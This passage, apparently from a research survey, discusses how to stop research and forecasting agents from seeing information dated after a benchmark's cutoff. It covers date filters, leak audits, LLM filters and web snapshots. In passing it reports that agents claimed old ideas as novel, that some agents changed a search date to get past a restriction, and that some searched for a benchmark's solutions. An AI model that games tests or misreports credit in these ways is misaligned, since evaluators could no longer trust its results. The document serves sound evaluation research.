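Of 175 proposals written by agents that had been given the decisive paper, 137 identified it as relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the idea. Seventy-one of the 175 claimed a further contribution, and in 37 of those the decisive paper already covered it. Supplying the paper did not clearly reduce exaggerated claims of novelty overall. An agent can therefore present an old idea as its own even when the collection contains the right paper.

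### Abstracts and missing papers

Abstracts are easier to collect and index than full papers, but they leave out most of the method. This made little difference in ScholarCatalyst, where letting an agent read introductions, method sections or whole papers changed its score by at most four percentage points. The task was to recognise useful papers, and an abstract is often enough for that. The result probably doesn't apply to an agent that has to carry out an experiment, because such an agent needs the settings, the data and the conditions under which a method fails.

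Missing papers are a more serious problem for tests of discovery. Suppose the original team solved a problem with one method and an agent tries another that would also work. If the testers built the collection from the source paper's references, it may lack papers on the second method. The agent's searches would then find nothing, making a sound approach look unpromising, and the test would reward agents for following the original team's method.

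ScholarCatalyst suggests that a collection limited to a paper's references or to a single subject area would miss many helpful papers. For questions about a particular subfield, the source paper did not cite 43.6% of the papers that its lead researcher marked as helpful. Nearly half of all the helpful papers came from outside the project's subject area.

Question-answering tests can check for missing evidence because the testers know what the answer requires. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave the strongest model they tested the supporting documents for the 34 questions it had missed when searching. It then answered 32 of them correctly, so its failures came mainly from trouble finding or using evidence that was in the collection. Testers can't run the same check for every possible route to a discovery, but they can at least include the literature on several plausible approaches and read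 the logs of failed runs to see whether the agent searched for something that existed at the time but was not in the collection.

### Collections that contain the answer

BrowseComp-Plus contains the answer to every question, usually on more than one page. This is appropriate because it tests whether an agent can find and combine evidence. SAGE also needs its target papers to be in the collection. A date rule would serve little purpose in such tests, except to keep the right answer from changing.

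When the agent is supposed to discover something, however, the testers must leave out the source paper and every other document that reports its finding. Otherwise, the agent can copy the finding, and fixing the collection only gives every agent the same chance to do so.

They could try to remove those documents one at a time. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did something similar with BrowseComp-Plus, removing all the pages labelled as evidence or as containing the answer and keeping only the distractors. This is a useful check on memory, because an agent that still answers correctly probably didn't get the answer from its search results.

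Removing documents by label misses any that are unlabelled, though. The BrowseComp-Plus team acknowledges that some relevant pages may be unlabelled, and *From Crawled to Published* reports a median of two documents per question that repeat the answer, and up to ten. At web scale, labelling every relevant document becomes unmanageable. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues labelled an average of about 143 documents per question that support at least one step of the reasoning, for the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions they kept, and they still expect to have missed some.

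A collection that ends before the finding became public is safer. The Wikipedia copy from November 2023 cannot contain a result that first appeared in 2025, so nobody has to check the date of each page. This works only if the whole collection stops at that date. ScholarCatalyst's collection includes some later papers that its source papers cite, so it still needs a cutoff for each question.

With a closed collection, the agent loses access to recent work. In the invented example of the coding model, a collection that ends in December 2025 would exclude every document that reveals the answer, but also the harmless February 2026 version of the related paper. A per-document rule like the one Miao and colleagues use would keep that version, but the testers would have to get every date right.

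## Date filters on general search engines

Closed collections and scholarly tools usually leave out researchers' less formal output, such as code repositories, project pages and forum posts. General search engines cover this material, and several offer a date filter, so the easiest way to give an agent literature from before a given date is to add a cutoff to an ordinary web search. On Google, adding "before:2026-03-03" to a query is meant to limit results to pages from before 3 March 2026.

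### What the filter checks

Google's help page describes "before:" as a way to find documents last updated before a given date. Google has to estimate that date. According to its advice to site owners, it uses several signals, including the date printed on the page and the dates in the page's code, because any one of them can be wrong. If Google knew the correct date for every page, the filter would work well, because it would exclude any page edited after the cutoff.

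Danny Sullivan, Google's search liaison, gave some of the reasons in a post quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google before* (2025). Sites have no standard way to mark a publication date, some give no date at all, and some change older pages without indicating it. Sullivan also said that the date operators were still in beta, six years after their launch.

The filter compares the estimated date with the cutoff, but the agent reads the page as it stands today. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, write the filtered results as:

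E = { d ∈ S(Q, W_T) : date(d) ≤ t }

Here t is the cutoff and T is the later day of the search. W_T is the web on day T, S(Q, W_T) is what the engine finds there for the queries Q, and date(d) is the date attached to page d. The tester actually wants S(Q, W_t), the results from the web as it stood at the cutoff.

A search engine's date filter drops pages with no date, even if they were online before the cutoff. It also admits pages that were rewritten after the cutoff but kept their early date, such as a preview of a sports match that the site later turned into a report of the result.

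### An audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from retrospective forecasting, in which a model predicts past events using only information from before they happened. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses 393 questions whose outcomes became known between 2021 and 2025, taken from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus.

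A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question from its title and background. The team ran these on Google with "before:" and on DuckDuckGo with its date-range filter, using the day the question opened as the cutoff. They collected about 100 different pages per question and downloaded the current text of each, for a total of 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

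OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then judged every page. It received the question, the correct answer, the cutoff date and the text, and looked for anything that was not public before the cutoff. It scored each page on this scale:

- 0: nothing from after the cutoff, or nothing relevant to the question
- 1: later information on the same topic that doesn't help with the answer
- 2: a weak hint
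- 3: a major leak, which settles part of the question or strongly implies the answer
- 4: the answer itself

About a third of the pages contained information from after the cutoff (33.2% on Google and 34.5% on DuckDuckGo). Most of it was harmless, but each question had around 100 pages, so serious leaks were still common.

| Share of questions with at least one page scoring | Google | DuckDuckGo |
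|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 or more | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 or more (major leak) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To check the judge, two people scored 134 pages on the same scale and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge matched their score on 76.1% of the pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most of its errors were off by one step. Of the 23 pages the judge scored 4, the people also scored 18 as 4 and scored the other five as 3.

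That is good agreement for single pages, but the figures per question are less reliable because one wrongly flagged page is enough to count a question as leaky. With 100 clean pages per question, a judge that wrongly flagged 1% of clean pages would count about 63% of questions as leaky. A check of 134 pages can't rule out an error rate that low, so the true shares of leaky questions could be noticeably smaller.

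The figures may also be too low, because the team cut long pages to their most relevant passages and the judge may have missed leaks in the text that was removed. The team also notes that it tested only two search engines and one forecasting site, and did not test any remedy.

Leaks were more common for older cutoffs, probably because sites have had longer to change the older pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. The pattern was the same on DuckDuckGo.

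Date filters can also leak later information when the cutoff is recent. In September 2026, Tao and Li's team recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open prediction-market questions. Once the outcomes were known, they repeated the queries with date filters, and the new results effectively revealed the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. These queries probably leak more than average because the plan for each question included a search for the source that would settle it.

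### How much the leaks help

El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaked pages affect forecast accuracy. They used the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The test used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the training cutoff of the forecasting model, again gpt-oss-120b. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages (about 74 per question), and 0.108 with only the pages rated 3 or 4 (about five per question). The paper's summary gives the last figure as 0.10.

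This shows how much a leak can help, but not how much date-filtered search inflates scores on an average test. The team chose only questions for which at least one page gave the answer, and removed the clean pages in the leaky condition. In a real run, an agent would find a few leaky pages among dozens of clean ones and might never open them. The team also acknowledges that, because the same model served as judge and forecaster, it may have misread some pages in the same way both times.

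The result eases the worry about wrongly flagged pages, because the flagged pages would not have cut the score by more than half if most of them had been harmless.

### Four routes past the filter

The audit identifies four ways in which later information gets through, but it doesn't count how often each occurs.

The simplest leak comes from a page updated after the cutoff. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a database of missile tests that a think tank had first published in 2017 and kept up to date through 2023. Some pages change every day. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Yahoo Finance's page of historical share prices, which has an old date and a fixed address but a table that runs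 up to the present. The search engine's preview of such a page can reveal the answer before the agent opens the page.

Related-content boxes leak later information even when the article itself is unchanged. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but the site displayed links to other stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that reader comments and advertisements around an old text also change.

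Wrong dates are harder to guard against because the error can be on the page itself. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, the search returned a page that gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Some scholarly tools check the dates of results a second time, but this would not have caught the page if the check relied on the page's stated date.

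The fourth route is a clue from absence. One question, with a cutoff in October 2021, was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025 that listed no such war, so a model could infer that the answer was no. The team capped such clues at a score of 3 because a page may omit an event that did happen. The date filter must also fail for such a page to appear. In this case the page's address contained "2025/06", so the engine had either misdated the page or ignored the date.

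### Papers, repositories, project pages and forum posts

Newspapers everywhere report an election result, while a research finding may appear on only a handful of pages, so the audit's percentages for forecasting questions don't carry over to research tasks. The same routes still apply, and the way each kind of page works suggests where they matter most.

| Page | Updated content | Related-content boxes | Wrong dates | Clues from absence |
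|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | Rare in a stored PDF, common on a preprint's main page | Lists of citing and similar papers | Records that give only a year | Surveys that their writers keep current |
| Code repository | Very common, as the front page changes in place | Links to newer releases and discussions | The opening date may stand in for the last edit | A results table without a certain method |
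| Project page | Very common, especially in news and publication lists | Links to newer projects | Often no date at all | A project list without a follow-up |
| Forum post | Edits and later replies | Recent or similar threads | Usually right for the post, wrong for the replies | Little to infer |

Repositories and project pages look like the greatest risk. In the invented example of the coding model, suppose the team had opened its repository in January and added the result to the front page on 3 March. An engine that dated the repository to January would return it under a cutoff of 3 March, and the agent would read the answer. Repositories keep their history, so a careful tester could supply the last version from before the cutoff, but most project pages offer no similar record.

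Forum posts leak later information mainly through replies. A January question about why models hide failed tests may have an April reply that links to the paper and summarises it.

Missing information is probably a weaker clue in research than in forecasting. If an up-to-date timeline lists no war, there was almost certainly no war. But researchers often don't publish failures, so a method missing from a survey may have failed or may never have been tried.

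Some testers of research agents avoid the problem by disabling general web search, as Li and colleagues did in BioStudyBench. This protects the answer better than a date filter does, but the agent also loses access to repositories and forum posts that were public at the time.

### Having a model read each result

A tester who wants to keep web search can add a second check by having a language model read each result and remove any with content from after the cutoff date. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built and audited such a filter in *OracleProto* for 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no forecasting questions. The agent can make up to four searches, each returning five results. The cutoff is the day before the question's recorded resolution date, and content from the cutoff day is allowed. The search service filters by this date before the model checks the results, and the agent cannot change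 the date.

A small, cheap model from the Qwen family then receives the cutoff and each result's title, address, publication date and text. It is instructed to drop any result that mentions an event that happened, a scheduled event or speculation tied to a time after the cutoff. If it is uncertain, it drops the result. The software also removes results for which the model gives no valid verdict.

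The filter model does not receive the question or the answer. Chai and colleagues gave their filter both, so that it can also remove anything that strongly implies the answer. With their filter on, five agents scored 25 to 37 points lower out of 100 than they did on the open web. Some of that drop may come from losing good evidence, because a filter that has the answer can remove an article that really dates from before the cutoff but pointed to what later happened.

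Ma and colleagues drew a random sample of 10,000 results that had passed their filter and had GPT 6.1 Sol look for facts from after the cutoff. It flagged 137, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the results that the model had not flagged. This is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 0.3% among unflagged results, so the overall rate could be as high as 1.7%.

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found a similar rate with a different search engine and filter model. A second model flagged 21 of nearly 1,400 retained results, about 1.5%, but nobody checked its output by hand.

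These rates count any later fact, even one unrelated to the question, so the answer itself should get through less often. But the OracleProto audit also misses answers that appeared on the cutoff day. One question, about the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, had a recorded resolution date of 8 June. The search returned a report from 7 June that named them, and the filter kept it, as its rule required. One model found the report and answered correctly in all three attempts. Excluding the whole day the answer came out, as Miao and colleagues do, would have prevented this.

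### What the filter removes

In a separate comparison with four models, the filter kept only 40% to 43% of the search results. Ma and colleagues ran each model without search, with date-limited search alone, and with date-limited search plus the filter. Both search conditions used the same stored results, and scores are out of 100.

| Model | No search | Date limit and filter | Date limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
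| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Removing the filter raised scores by 13 to 16 points, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test. So someone comparing two published scores without knowing which filter each used could easily rank the models wrongly.

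Leakage accounts for only part of the 13 to 16 points, because the filter also drops legitimate schedules and predictions and makes mistakes. In one run it removed a page from September 2025 because it judged that date to be later than April 2026. Murphy's filter caught 320 of 341 leaks by the second model's count, but it also dropped 577 clean results, nearly a third of all the clean ones. On a question outside that count, it dropped a page about the usual June weather in Dijon, which it mistook for a report of that month's weather.

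Correctly removing an updated article can still distort the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original version may have supported the wrong conclusion. A forecaster at the time might have been misled by it, so removing the page can make a model look better than it is. The same could happen in research if a removed page had originally contained advice against a method that later turned out to work.

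Research findings are also difficult for a filter that looks for dates. A sentence about an election result refers to an event on a known day, but a sentence such as "accuracy is lowest when the relevant document is in the middle" contains no date. If it appears on an undated project page, the filter has little evidence of when the finding was made. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss claims whose timing is only implicit. Such claims are probably much more common in research than in the news, so a rate of 1.37% may be optimistic for research tasks. Giving the filter the answer would help it recognise the finding, but it might then remove earlier papers that suggested the same idea.

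### Small leak rates add up

Even 1.37% becomes a problem when an agent reads many results. If each result leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an agent meets at least one leak in n results is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a leak rate of p = 0.0137 and n = 50 filtered results, the formula gives an agent a 1 − 0.9863^50, or about 50%, chance of seeing later information. The agents in OracleProto saw only about eight results, since they retrieved at most 20 and roughly 40% of those were kept, so their chance was about 10%. For a research agent that reads 200 results, the chance is 94%. Keeping it below 5% over 50 results would require a leak rate of about one in 1,000.

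Independence is only an approximation, because leaks cluster. If many sites report an outcome, several results for that question will leak, while another question may have no leaks. Different queries also return the same page again. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer runs contain a leak, but those runs tend to contain more than one. As a rough measure of this effect, the 21 flagged results in Murphy's audit belonged to 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent searched the web, whereas 21 leaks scattered at random would have reached about 18.

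However, an agent's own searches can make leaks more likely. An agent that sees a hint of a later finding may search for it by name, and the results of that search are more likely to leak than the average result in an audit. A research agent that follows leads over dozens of searches has many chances to do this.

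## Stored snapshots of the web

A search engine's date filter limits which pages an agent can open, but the agent still reads the current version of each page. A web snapshot solves this by serving an old copy instead. El Lahib and colleagues recommend either stronger safeguards or frozen, time-stamped snapshots.

To build a snapshot, a crawler (a program that visits pages automatically) downloads each page. The system stores the text with its capture date, the date of the download. The agent gets one tool that searches the stored copies and another that returns the stored text of a page.

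Because pages change, the system may hold several copies of page u, captured at times c₁ < c₂ < … For a cutoff t, it should serve:

version(u, t) = the copy of u with the largest cᵢ ≤ t

If every copy is later than the cutoff t, no copy should be served. To exclude copies dated exactly t, a tester can use < instead of ≤.

A capture date is more reliable than a publication date because the system records it at download, and the copy can't contain text written later. Filtering by capture date therefore works even for undated project pages and old pages that their owners keep editing.

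Suppose a crawler visited the repository in the invented coding-model example on 20 January, before the team added its result, and again on 15 March, after the team had added it. With a cutoff at the start of 3 March, the agent gets the January copy, which doesn't contain the result or anything useful the team added in February. If the crawler had made only the March visit, the agent would not find the repository at all.

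### Crawling the web for each task

FutureSearch, a company that does research and forecasting with AI, collects web pages separately for each task. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's search tool, RetroSearch, and 89 web research tasks that use it. About 40% of the tasks come from FutureSearch's client work.

The team runs the crawl when it creates the task. A program first searches for background on the subject, uses what it finds to write more specific searches, and then expands each of those. For a task about notable cybersecurity incidents, it might search for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports. A scraping service then downloads the pages.

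The team did not use an agent for this because it might collect the pages that similar agents would look for, which would give those agents an advantage in the test.

The number of stored pages varies widely with the type of task:

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Median stored pages per task | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather key evidence on a question | 9 | 110,946 | 44,000–189,000 |
| Find the original source of a claim | 11 | 38,518 | 15,000–63,000 |
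| Find a dataset | 12 | 20,627 | 10,000–37,000 |
| Derive a number from other figures | 10 | 17,042 | 6,000–27,000 |
| List everything that fits a description | 10 | 15,940 | 6,000–35,000 |
| Find a number | 18 | 15,284 | 5,000–39,000 |
| Compile a dataset | 7 | 15,233 | 5,000–25,000 |
| Judge whether a claim is true | 12 | 9,993 | 4,000–22,000 |

FutureSearch has since expanded the benchmark to 169 tasks, each with 10,000 to 100,000 stored pages.

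RetroSearch handles an agent's query in five steps:

1. It runs the query on Google's live search.
2. It looks up each result in its own database and in other archives, including Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.
3. It drops every result that has no stored copy.
4. A small language model writes a new preview of each remaining page from the first 5,096 characters of the stored text.
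5. The agent receives the results in Google's usual format.

The new previews are needed because Google's own previews come from the current page and could reveal later text. However, the opening of a long page may omit the passage that matched the query, so an agent may skip a page it needs.

RetroSearch freezes the pages but not the search results. Google's ranking changes, so the same query can return a different selection a month later. As newer pages fill more of Google's results, RetroSearch probably has to drop more results, which leaves the agent with fewer pages. The live ranking may also give the agent clues about what later became important, though Bosse and colleagues assume that this effect is minimal.

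Frozen pages can also contain the answer if it was already online when they were saved. About a quarter of the tasks ask the agent to reproduce published research, such as Epoch AI's data on AI models or an analysis by the consulting firm Deloitte. The team had to block those sources, but a blocklist can miss other pages that contain the answer. A test made from a published paper has the same problem if the testers crawl the web after the paper comes out.

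### Crawling before the answer exists

Forecasting tests avoid this problem because the testers can crawl the web before the outcome is known. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) used RetroSearch this way, with tens of thousands of stored pages for each question.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes the second edition of a set of forecasting questions. The first edition had 299 questions. Those in the second date from October 2025 and resolved by December. The crawl stored 6,000 to 19,000 web pages per question, for a total of 16.2 million documents, of which 8.7 million were unique.

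The team dropped 82 of the 1,499 original questions, some because of poor timing between the question, the crawl and the outcome. The stored pages may report an event that happens before the crawl ends, and the agent lacks recent news if the crawl ends long before the forecast date.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* says that the stored pages are mostly news, with some datasets, government filings and analyst reports, and that the company's own research agents collect them. The forecasting sets may therefore be biased toward pages that suit similar agents, a bias the Deep Research Bench team tried to avoid.

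The third edition has 2,386 questions, and its agents forecast from simulated dates in late April or May 2026. According to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the server stores the cutoff dates for each question and returns no document from after the simulated date, whatever the agent requests. A forecast with a frontier model costs about $1, so one pass over an earlier 1,907-question version cost about $2,000. Scores arrive within hours instead of the months a live tournament takes.

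FutureSearch also checked the questions on which Claude Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Every source that mattered to those forecasts had a publication date before the simulated date. This is reassuring about the model's best results, but the check doesn't cover its other forecasts. Someone could also have edited a page between the simulated date and the crawl without changing its publication date.

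*FutureSim* (2026) uses one stored collection of 7.36 million articles from 141 news sources for all its questions. The agent starts with 7.12 million of them and gets about 2,800 more on each of 88 simulated days. The team chose stored articles after finding faults in the date filters of commercial search services such as Brave. A news collection is of little use for most research tasks, but testers could release papers and repositories to an agent in the same way.

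Crawling in advance is harder for a test of discovery, because nobody knows which problems researchers are about to solve. Testers could store the literature on several active subjects, wait for new papers, and make tasks from those. That would take months and would not work for papers already out. For those, testers need copies of the literature that someone else made before the papers appeared.

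### One index for any past date

Exa, which sells web search for AI agents, offers stored copies of web pages. Its *Changelog* (2026) announced the service, Exa Snapshot, as a research preview in September 2026. The stored page versions span two decades. The tester adds a date and time to a request, and the service returns search results or page contents as of that moment. Each task can have its own cutoff, and testers don't have to crawl anything themselves.

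Searches and requests for page contents have separate date settings, so the tester must set both. The tester should also check that the settings still work. In April 2026, Exa began ignoring its two crawl-date parameters, startCrawlDate and endCrawlDate. It still accepted requests that contained them, and its responses included no warning until October. A tester who relied on endCrawlDate to exclude newer pages could have lost that protection without seeing an error.

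*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) uses Exa Snapshot so that every agent searches the web as of 1 October 2026. The benchmark comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to build AI tests. It has 26 engineering tasks, including speeding up a database and designing an aircraft, and agents have between 4 and 18 hours for each.

A search returns up to ten results with short excerpts. Opening a page returns text stored at or before the cutoff, never the live page. An agent can make up to 50 searches and 100 page requests per run. The tools add the cutoff to every request without showing it to the agent. They run outside the agent's workspace, which has no network access, so the agent can't change the date as Xian and colleagues' agents did.

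This snapshot gives every agent the same web and excludes the benchmark itself, which was released in November. It does not hide published methods, which the agents are free to use. Cole and colleagues require anyone who runs the benchmark with search to use a snapshot from before its release. Some agents searched for solutions to the benchmark but found nothing.

A snapshot suits this purpose well because the testers know exactly when they released their tasks, while the date a scientific finding first became public is often less certain.

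### Testing the index for leaks

Cole and colleagues report several tests of the snapshot. They don't make clear whether Mercor or Exa ran them, which matters because Exa sells the service.

One test used 1,100 objects created after their cutoffs, and the service returned none of them. Zero leaks in 1,100 trials does not mean that the leak rate is zero. If the service leaks each such object with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^1100. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

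p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1100) ≈ 0.0027

The leak rate is therefore below about 0.3%, if the 1,100 objects resemble those an agent would look for. For any test without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

At a leak rate of 0.27%, an agent that looks once for each source paper in a benchmark of 100 rediscovery tasks still has about a 24% chance of finding at least one. The test also covers only new objects, so it doesn't measure leaks from old pages to which someone has added the answer.

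A second test checked the content that the searches returned. Content that was undatable or from after the cutoff appeared in 3 of 300 sessions that searched for research papers (1%) and in 1 of 300 that searched for code libraries (0.3%). With so few sessions, the true rates could be as high as about 2.9% and 1.8%. Some of this content may have been harmless, since text without a clear date is not necessarily from after the cutoff.

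These rates look much lower than those of a date filter followed by a language model. Ma and colleagues found later facts in 1.37% of the results that passed their filter. At that rate, a page of ten results would contain at least one later fact about 13% of the time. The comparison is rough because their audit covered forecasting questions and the snapshot audit covered papers and code.

### Why beating the market is a warning sign

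A third test used 150 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. If a bet that pays $1 when an event happens costs 60 cents, traders are treating the event as about 60% likely. The price reflects what many people with money at stake knew at the time, so a model that reads only what was public then should rarely do much better over many questions. If it does, it has probably read something the traders could not.

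With the snapshot, the model's forecasts scored as well as the market price at each question's cutoff. With only a publication-date filter, they beat the market price by 0.052 in Brier score. Only the search method changed, so forecasting skill can't explain the difference.

If the market's average Brier score were 0.20 (an invented figure), a model that predicted the leaked questions perfectly and matched the market on the rest would need leaks on 26% of the questions to beat it by 0.052 (0.052 / 0.20 = 0.26).

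Scoring level with the market does not prove that the snapshot is free of leaks, because a few leaks could raise a weaker model's score to that level.

The Polymarket sample is also too small to detect rare leaks. When FutureSearch compared two of its forecasting systems on 1,810 questions, the uncertainty in the difference was about ±0.003. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it would be about ±0.010 for the same comparison on 150 questions. With an average market score of 0.20, leaks on 5% of the questions would change the result by only 0.010. The Polymarket test does still show that leaks on the scale of the date filter's are very unlikely.

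### Pages that nobody stored

A snapshot can be free of leaks and still lack much of what a researcher could have read. Bosse and colleagues found Common Crawl useful but often incomplete, because important sites, including most news sites, block its crawler. FutureSearch fills some of these gaps with a scraping service that can reach difficult pages.

For research tasks, a web snapshot's likely gaps are papers behind publishers' paywalls, new repositories that few pages link to, and small project pages that crawlers seldom visit. Crawlers probably visit well-known laboratories' pages more often, so a snapshot may cover those laboratories' work better than that of smaller groups.

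A crawl made for particular tasks also misses pages that its builders had no reason to look for. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that agents can research only what the test's creators chose to collect. Chai and colleagues similarly object that a frozen snapshot is a small selection from the web of the time.

FutureSearch deals with this mainly by storing far more pages than an agent will read. In the second edition of its forecasting benchmark, a typical agent read 5 to 20 pages in full, out of roughly 10,000 stored for the question. In Deep Research Bench, agents can also open pages collected for other tasks if they fall within the permitted time window.

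Even a very large crawl can, like a closed collection, lack the papers behind an unusual approach. A general index such as Exa's should have this problem less often, because nobody built it around the tasks.

Every RetroSearch query starts with live results, so a tester could measure the gap by logging the results RetroSearch drops and counting how many of those pages already existed at the cutoff. If many did, a low score may reflect pages missing from the collection more than the agent's ability.

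*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* gives agents more to read by letting them search both an archive and the live web, each limited to material published before the forecast date. But on the live web, the testers again have to deal with edited pages and wrong dates.

### Copies made at different times

A web page often consists of several files, such as the main text, images and scripts. *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) explains that archives rarely capture all of them at once, partly because crawlers limit their requests to avoid burdening a site. One of its examples is a weather forecast page that the Internet Archive, a public web archive, captured in December 2004. The archive captured five embedded files at other times, so a reader could see one day's forecast beside another day's map.

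The time between captures does not show whether the parts of a stored page match, because a file may change within seconds of the main page's capture and a logo may stay the same for months. Checking for a match requires comparing the capture times, the dates of the last changes and the content itself.

Mismatches can occur even when every old version is available. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) describes software that shows wiki pages as they stood on a past date. A wiki keeps the old versions of its images and other files, so the software could in principle rebuild a page exactly. But it combined the old text with the current images, scripts and stylesheets, so an old article could appear with a much newer chart.

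A wrong image matters little to an agent that receives only text. Text that a page loads from a separate file, such as a results table or a comment thread, is more dangerous. If the archive captured the table in April but dates the page by its main file from February, the agent could read April's results under a March cutoff. A safer rule is to date the whole page by its latest part:

capture date of the page = max(capture dates of its parts)

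A snapshot can also contain pages captured at different times. An agent might get a software library's documentation from January and its code from September. Even if both predate the cutoff, so that nothing has leaked, the agent could lose hours following instructions that no longer match the code. A researcher at the time could have opened the current version of both.

### Sites that an agent needs to use

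A stored page records what a site showed the crawler, but it can't respond to new input. The crawler can store a scientific database's search form and the results of a few queries, but not the results of every query an agent might make. The same is true of online calculators, interactive maps and pages behind a login.

OWE-Bench largely avoids this by letting agents read about software packages in the snapshot but not download packages, code, data or models. Agents have to work with what the testers have already installed. This is reasonable when the testers know which tools a task requires, but in open-ended research, choosing data and tools is part of the work.

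The snapshot's cutoff does not apply to live download servers, such as those Li and colleagues approved, so dated copies are safer where they exist. Software registries usually keep old releases with their dates, so testers can often rebuild a past set of packages more easily than a past website.

### Storage and copyright

Storing the text for one benchmark is fairly cheap. If each page takes up 100 kilobytes, the 8.7 million unique pages in the second edition of Bench to the Future would total about 870 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the agents will probably cost more over time, since a single pass over the third edition costs thousands of dollars.

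An index with two decades of page versions is so large that few testers could build their own. Most therefore depend on a company such as Exa, whose service is still a preview. If Exa changed its index or withdrew the service, other researchers could not repeat the test on the same pages. Miao and colleagues store every response, but this reduces the risk only for pages that an earlier agent opened.

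Copyright makes it harder to share a snapshot, because testers who publish other people's pages may need permission from thousands of owners. Many news sites already block Common Crawl's crawler. Testers can instead keep the pages on their own server and let others search them. FutureSearch asks people who want to run agents on its benchmarks to contact the company. Hosted search avoids distributing the whole collection, but outsiders then have more trouble checking the stored pages for leaks.

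## Hindsight that remains when every date is right

Even if a snapshot contains nothing from after the cutoff, the agent can still pick up hints about the future, because the testers built the test later. A present-day search engine ranks the old documents, someone who has read the source paper may choose them, and someone who knows the result writes the question. These hints can come from documents whose text and dates are both correct, whereas the clues from absence that El Lahib and colleagues describe came from pages with later content.

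### Search results in an order from the future

A date filter limits which pages a search engine returns, but not how it orders them. Paleka and colleagues point out that Google ranks pages from 2022 with its current algorithm and models, which may place a page higher because it later turned out to matter. They credit this hypothesis to the writer Gwern Branwen, who raised it in an online comment in 2024.

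Their examples come from ordinary web searches. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only in the debate about the Covid-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6", limited to before 2020, returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, a topic with little connection to that date before January 2021. These results strongly suggest that later events influenced the ranking, but they don't prove it, because we don't know how Google would have ranked the same pages at the time.

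The same thing could happen in the invented coding-model example. Suppose 40 papers from before March 2026 propose ways to make models report their failures, and an obscure one trains a chatbot on its own admitted mistakes. Once the new result is out, hundreds of papers cite the obscure one. A search engine that uses citations to rank results now puts it first, so an agent that reads only the top five results starts with the right idea. A researcher searching in February might never have scrolled down to it.

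Order matters because models lean on what they read first. Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, had models write research ideas from sets of eight papers. To measure a paper's influence, they removed it and checked how much the model's predictions for the same text changed:

A_k = average over positions j of JS(π_j, π_j^(−k))

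Here π_j is the model's probability distribution for the next token (a word or part of one) at position j, and π_j^(−k) is the distribution without paper k. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. Even when the team shuffled the papers, the one shown first had between 21.7% and 34.5% of the total influence, compared with the 12.5% expected if position made no difference.

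Some search tools also show an old paper's current citation count. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting research, avoids this by giving citation counts as of the date of the paper the model has to predict.

### Testing a ranking for hindsight

A matched-pair test can measure this effect. The simplest version uses pairs of papers that looked alike at the cutoff, with the same subject, age and number of citations, but only one of which later became prominent. A ranking without hindsight should put the later success first in about half of the pairs. With n pairs, the standard error of that share is about 0.5/√n, so a shift from 50% to 55% is twice the standard error when there are about 400 pairs.

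Cole and colleagues report a matched-pair test of the web snapshot used in OWE-Bench. The snapshot slightly favoured papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff. Live search favours them about as much, so serving old copies of pages evidently did not reduce the bias. Cole and colleagues don't quantify the bias, but their test is better evidence than a few striking searches, and it covers the kind of material that research agents read.

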